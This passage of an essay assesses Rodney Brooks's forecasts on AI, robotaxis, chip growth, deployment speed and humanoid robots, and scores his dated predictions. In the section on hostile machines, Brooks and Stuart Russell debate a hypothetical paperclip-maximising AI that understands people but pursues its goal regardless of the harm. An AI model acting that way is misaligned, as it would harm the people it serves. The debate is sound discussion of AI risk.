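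Figures on AI chips support Brooks's caution better. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Over three years, the 2023 rate would multiply the quarterly total by about 216 and the later rate by about 16, so anyone who extrapolated from 2023 made the iPod mistake on a smaller scale.

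The slower rate is still much faster than Moore's law, and the measured growth depends on the choice of measure. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Brooks is right that exponentials end, but his essay gives no method for predicting when this one will.

### Hollywood scenarios and hostile machines

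Brooks thinks that people who fear superintelligent AI make the same mistake as film-makers who change one thing and leave the rest of the world alone. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective calls an almost human robot from a coin-operated pay phone. Brooks expects that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, the world would have adapted to many lesser machines. He writes that "the really grumpy machines" would come first, then belligerent ones, before any murderous superintelligence.

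Brooks had other reasons for dismissing the danger. The standard thought experiment is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns everything within reach into them. Brooks said such a machine could never exist, because to outwit human society it would have to understand people very well, and so would understand the trouble it was causing. He suspected that researchers had found an interesting intellectual problem and exaggerated its urgency. He also noted that people had lived and worked for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than we are and have desires of their own, without proving any theorems about them.

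A reader objected that a machine might understand people but not care. Brooks addressed only the point about understanding, replying that a machine would have to know what people need to trick them out of it. The reader conceded this but repeated that the machine would still have no reason to care, and Brooks did not reply.

Russell made the same objection at greater length in October 2019, in an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He quoted Brooks's sentence about the machine that subverts society and argued that Brooks had defined the problem in a way that makes the bad outcome inevitable. If the best plan for reaching a goal harms the people who set it, they must have left something they value out of the goal. The machine may know that its plan does harm, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid the harm, so the problems, Russell writes, "are none of its concern". He compares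 this with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

Russell has the better argument here, because an AI could know what people want without wanting them to have it, just as a swindler can. Brooks's comparison with horses doesn't help him either, since people controlled horses by being cleverer than them. Russell's comparison is with chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it.

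Brooks's point about gradual change is harder to dismiss, and Russell's logical argument does not address it. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of Russell's book posted on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes the related argument that nobody knows even roughly how people will organise such distant systems, so it is hard to prepare for the right problem. The systems might, it suggests, consist of many small services with narrow powers. Russell answers that when to start depends on how long the preparation takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing.

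Brooks assumed that people would have plenty of time to learn from each stage as grumpy machines gave way to dangerous ones. People will have less time if AI speeds up its own development, as METR's assessment suggests it has begun to.

### Speed of deployment

The last error is to assume that the world adopts new technology as quickly as websites change. Releasing new software costs almost nothing, but physical equipment is expensive and people keep it. Brooks's examples include B-52 bombers that entered service in 1961, with plans to fly them until at least 2040, and factory computers that still ran a version of Windows from 1990. Most factories rely on programmable logic controllers, which manufacturers introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays and which technicians still program as though they were relays. Consultants may spend weeks finding out what is on a production line before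 anyone rewires it. One large maker of this equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

Of the seven, this error is the most useful for predicting change in factories and on roads. It is irrelevant to when AGI will arrive, because it concerns what happens after a technology exists. Brooks returned to the subject in August 2026 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which separates four processes that he thinks people confuse.

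| Process | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model in 1943, success at labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype spreads | Very fast, with no figure given | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses: none in mid-2025, now everywhere |
| A well-engineered product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
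| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, container shipping |

Brooks's twenty-year figure for software looks too high. Facebook passed a billion users eight years after its launch. Linux fits the figure partly because Brooks counts up to the point when a rival company gave in, although by his own account every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years. Twenty years is more plausible for software that replaces something a business already depends on.

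AI software has spread much faster than that. Anthropic began selling access to Claude in 2023. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to a company filing covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The combined revenue of the leading AI companies also grew, so not all of this came at competitors' expense. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this total, which excludes Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

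Businesses were also doing more than trying it out. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and Anthropic made an operating loss. Revenue also doesn't measure how far customers have reorganised their work around the software, which is the slow part in Brooks's account.

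A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles were getting shorter. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his essay, and that there was no reason to think the present was an exception. Past cases are a sensible starting point for a forecast, but twelvefold growth in a year should lead a forecaster to move away from them.

His estimate for the economy has held up better so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially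 cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. These results are compatible with Brooks's statement that "we are not on the verge of the elimination of coding as a job" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

However, four years of experience with chatbots is too little to confirm a claim about fifty years. Brooks's historical cases also all involve technologies that people had to install, learn to use and build businesses around. An AI that could do most office work could do some of that work itself, though people would still have to do physical tasks such as rewiring factories.

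## Brooks's dated predictions and how he has scored them

Brooks told Fridman that it annoyed him when people's predictions failed and everyone forgot them. On 1 January 2018, he had published his own predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to post a review of them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He calls these posts scorecards.

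Nearly all the dates have one of three labels. "NET 2032" (no earlier than) means something will not happen before 2032. "BY 2032" means it will have happened by then. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together give a window.

Brooks chose the dates by asking how much of the technology already existed. He expected a very long wait for anything not yet demonstrated in a laboratory, and a long one for anything that existed only as prototypes. If a version was already in wide use and only needed refinement, he thought it might come fairly soon, provided people wanted it. When he tried this method on IPv6, a system of internet addresses defined in 1996, he got universal adoption by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6's share of traffic still ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the category.

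In his scorecards, Brooks marks accurate predictions in green, those that were too pessimistic in red and those that were too optimistic in blue. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for results that look like something he had predicted for much later, but that companies achieved in a different way, usually with hidden human help (Brooks, 2025).

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Brooks's mark | Ordinary reading |
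|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis between arbitrary points in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo opened to the public in San Francisco in 2024 | Hemming and hawing | Wrong by eight years |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026 | Accurate, called early | Very probably accurate |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Accurate, called early | Accurate, but the date was far too early |
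| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | LLMs took over public attention in 2023 | Accurate | Half right |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Lab NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Chatbots can draw on past conversations | Too optimistic | Largely accurate |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Lab NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Brooks knew of no plausible demonstration in July 2026 | Accurate, called early | Accurate so far |
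| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Seven flights in 2025, then a two-year pause | NET accurate, BY too optimistic | The same |
| Regular Hyperloop service between two cities | NIML | The last companies closed | Accurate, called 26 years early | Very probably accurate |

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

Brooks often points out that self-driving cars are decades old. In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States with some human help. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brooks said that people see demonstrations like these and conclude that "we must be almost there", although engineers had been working on the problem for 35 years.

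Fridman answered that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was already running cars with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, Arizona. He had ridden in one as an ordinary passenger and did not consider it a demo. He had once thought driving by cameras alone would take three or four decades, and the progress kept surprising him. Brooks replied that in late 2020 Waymo was aiming for hundreds of rides a week, not thousands, and that nobody outside the company knew how many safety staff were watching the cars. He expected progress to speed up once cities altered their roads, as they had for the first cars.

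When Fridman pressed him for a date for driverless taxis in San Francisco, Brooks said that a service with more or less fixed stops, on the wide grid of streets north of Market Street, was "still a few years away". A service between any two points was "certainly not 10 years from now" but longer, and much longer if it had to go south of Market. This fits his 2018 prediction of no earlier than 2032.

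Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco, on both sides of Market Street, in June 2024, less than three years after the interview. Brooks was right about the limited service but badly wrong about the general one. He was also wrong about how it would happen, because the city did not build special lanes or ban human drivers.

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had described had arrived eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not accept that he had been wrong, because people still help the cars. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists three groups of workers: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who send instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. According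 to reports he mentioned in 2025, the remote staff step in every one to two miles, but the companies do not publish a figure.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes Waymo's explanation that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and promised software that would let the cars make more decisions without human help.

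Brooks raised his objection before the event. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reprints a January 2019 comment in which he said that "driverless" ruled out a human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". However, Waymo's staff do not steer or brake. Brooks himself says they send advice, and a taxi driver who asks a dispatcher for advice is still driving. He has a stronger complaint that Waymo chooses the pick-up point and sometimes drops him half a block from home, since his prediction specified arbitrary locations, but this shortfall is small compared with an eight-year error.

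He has a better defence that he hasn't used, which is that his prediction might still turn out to be right if profit is the test. In 2018 he wrote that his milestones were about sustainable businesses and that the true test was whether the owners of driverless taxis were making money. He says Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but he gives no figure for profit. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

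The service is no longer small. State data that Hubbard cites show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo gave about 4 million rides in all of 2024. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes further growth in October. But Brooks notes that Waymo pulled back from freeways in May after several safety incidents, and that its cars caused jams lasting hours in San Francisco on 4 July.

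Brooks's prediction about 50 cities will probably prove right, because Waymo would have to grow about 3.5-fold between September 2026 and the end of 2027 to prove him wrong. In July he agreed to count services with remote assistance for that prediction. If he did the same for the NET 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it as a clear miss.

### Language models and conversational memory

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He now counts LLMs as that thing. The timing was good, and the key paper had appeared in June 2017. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, and Brooks explains in the 2026 scorecard that they use the same kind of network with many more layers.

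Brooks's best defence is a reply he wrote under the original post. A reader named Yann had objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he had meant only that the hype would move on to "a new poster child". LLMs fit that description, though predicting a new focus for the hype is a much weaker claim than predicting a successor to deep learning. Brooks acknowledges that he did not foresee which technology it would be. Even in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

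Brooks judges his prediction about conversational agents more harshly. He had expected an agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns to appear in laboratory demonstrations no earlier than 2023 and as a product in 2025. In January 2024 he credited ChatGPT with avoiding repeated patterns but said it had no lasting memory, only the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he concluded that he had been too optimistic.

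Brooks told Fridman in 2021 that people could not refer to what they had discussed with Amazon's Alexa the day before, so it did not feel like talking to someone with an ongoing existence. He called memory of this kind a minimal requirement for friendship with a machine. Fridman thought such a companion could be built in the near term and would be easier to achieve than solving intelligence.

Chatbots now meet that requirement. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a paying user's past conversations, and its competitors have similar features. The software finds relevant notes or passages from earlier chats and adds them to the text the model reads, without changing the model itself. Brooks had written that LLMs would need "a side mechanism" of roughly this kind, but he also asked for an agent that seems to understand the flow of people's lives and emotions, which was not part of his original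 prediction. Judged by what he wrote in 2018, he was about right, though he has scored the prediction as a failure.

### The mouse, the dog and the six-year-old

Brooks has no prediction for AGI on the list. The closest are three about minds that most people would consider simpler than an adult's:

- An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, for which no day repeats another: NET 2030.
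- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: NET 2048.
- A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans: NIML.

None of these predictions can be used as a date for AGI. An AI could do every kind of office work without being as attentive as a dog, and "NET 2048" means only "no earlier than 2048," so the robot dog might never arrive. A reader named Tony objected to Brooks's order, because dogs evolved long before skilled hands and a robot only has to *seem* faithful. Brooks replied that he had used NET dates for both dogs and hands, so he had not really specified an order.

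In the text of his 2018 post, Brooks wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical capability, and that nobody had any real idea how to get to 5%. He admitted that he had made up the percentages. He also expected separate solutions to separate problems "for a long, long time", not one system that could suddenly do many things. That expectation has already proved wrong for work done on a computer.

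### Humanoid robots and human hands

Brooks is most confident about robots, where he has the most experience. He has been building humanoids since 1992, and Rethink shipped thousands of them. In March 2025 he posted *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, covering the period to 1 January 2036. One prediction is that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

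His argument is mainly about touch. People rely on sensing and controlling forces when they pick up an object without looking, or hold several small things while moving one of them. Brooks thinks that robot companies are collecting the wrong data, most of it visual, and training robots as though they were video game characters, without the weight and momentum of real bodies. He is sure that this will not produce dexterity within ten years, but less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

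He also thinks walking humanoids are dangerous. When one starts to lose its balance, it pumps energy into its joints to recover, and if that fails it can hit someone hard. Cutting the power, as the red stop button on an industrial robot does, may make it fall. A lighter robot does less damage but can't support an old person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs companies want humanoids for.

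Brooks also has a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady work after a laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. He says real work requires between 99.99% and 99.9999% reliability, which would take 20 to 40 years. He offers no data for this rule, and it can't apply equally to every job, because dropping a patient does far more harm than dropping a towel.

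The evidence on hands mostly supports him. In January 2026 he reported good progress with suction grippers, which can now pick items from jumbled piles, but very little with fingers. In July he wrote that nobody had a solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot helping an old person wash, use the toilet or get in and out of bed. Some manufacturers agree with him about the hype. The head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

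But he goes too far when he says that the humanoid companies' robots have not demonstrated any practical work. Agility Robotics's two-legged Digit has been moving plastic crates in a Georgia warehouse for a paying customer since 2024. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. These robots used simple grippers, so they do not refute his claim about hands, but they suggest that robots may become useful in homes and warehouses without human dexterity. Brooks expects specialised grippers to do well.

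His forecast will be hard to score in 2036 because "pathetic" has no measurable threshold, and he has already said that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. His other four predictions from 2025 are also loosely worded. He expects quantum computers to succeed at simulating physical systems rather than at general computation. He says the success of self-driving cars in the United States will depend on Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. He expects new kinds of neural network to appear, but with no clear winner by 2036. He also predicts that LLMs will need a lot of surrounding software to keep them under control, and that the most useful ones will be able to explain which data led to their answers. Only the prediction about Waymo and Zoox names something an outsider could easily check.

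### How much the scores mean

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can fail only if the event happens before its date. Brooks said electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and they were below 8.5% in 2025. The prediction counts as correct, although he calls the date "wildly optimistic". He also predicted that people on Mars would use cargo sent ahead no earlier than 2032 and have a permanent colony no earlier than 2036. He now doubts that anyone will land before 2040, but he still expects to check off both predictions as "not wrong".

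The original tables contain 53 dates: 36 NET, six NIML, ten BY and one with no label. So 42 of the 53, the NET and NIML ones, can be wrong only if the event happens sooner than Brooks predicted. Anyone who had labelled every item NIML would also have scored well, without giving any useful information about when to expect anything.

Brooks recognised part of this problem in January 2020, when he wrote that he might use light blue for NET predictions that still had not come true years after their dates had passed. The colour keys in his 2025 and 2026 scorecards do not include this category.

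He also gave no probabilities. When a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, anyone can check whether about 80% of them happened and so whether the forecaster is too confident or too cautious. Nobody can run that check on Brooks, because his labels do not distinguish a near-certainty from a hunch.

Brooks dated the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major city NET (no earlier than) 2022 in the 2018 post and the 2020 scorecard, but NET 2021 in the 2025 and 2026 scorecards. He says he has not changed the text of the predictions, and he does not explain the difference. It does not affect the result, because by his definition no such service exists yet.

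The BY dates are a better test, and they support his view that he tends to be too optimistic. He was right that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight by 2018 and that an American rocket would carry people into orbit by 2021. He expected a second American company to carry people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing didn't do so until June 2024. His predictions about the press and academic opinion are too vague to be much evidence of his accuracy.

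His admissions also make the record more credible. He says that Tesla's promises about owners renting out their self-driving cars "suckered" him. He also failed to foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, an exception to his rule that complex hardware spreads slowly. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later.

The car industry's forecasts did worse than his own. Brooks kept a list of 20 forecasts by executives, as they stood in March 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and by his reckoning all 18 failed. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020, and Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee joked that they would eat any on the road at the end of that year.

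The comparison slightly favors Brooks, because he judges the executives by the same strict definition of self-driving under which his own NET 2032 date still stands. If Waymo's service counts, a prediction of driverless taxis in San Francisco for 2020 was four years too early, and Brooks's date was eight years too late. But some of the executives promised fully autonomous cars, as Jaguar Land Rover did for 2024, and Brooks was clearly more accurate about those.

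### The July 2026 revision

On 26 July 2026 Brooks retired his long tables and judged seven predictions before their dates had passed. Six had NET dates of 2027 or 2028 that he considered safe: taxis in 50 cities, a city-centre ban on human drivers, electric car sales, physical help for old people, parcel delivery to the door and regular tourist flights to orbit.

The seventh prediction was wrong. Brooks had expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but Virgin Galactic had not flown since June 2024, and Blue Origin paused its flights in January to focus on landing people on the Moon. He introduces the prediction as correct, then admits a few paragraphs later that he was too optimistic.

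That leaves 19 predictions open, five of them NIML. He will now discuss each one only when its date comes up. Three NET dates fall in 2030, for dexterous hands, an expensive robot that can get around almost any American home, and the artificial mouse. The next prediction that could prove too optimistic is that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. He says it is "in grave danger", and his remaining hope is Singapore.
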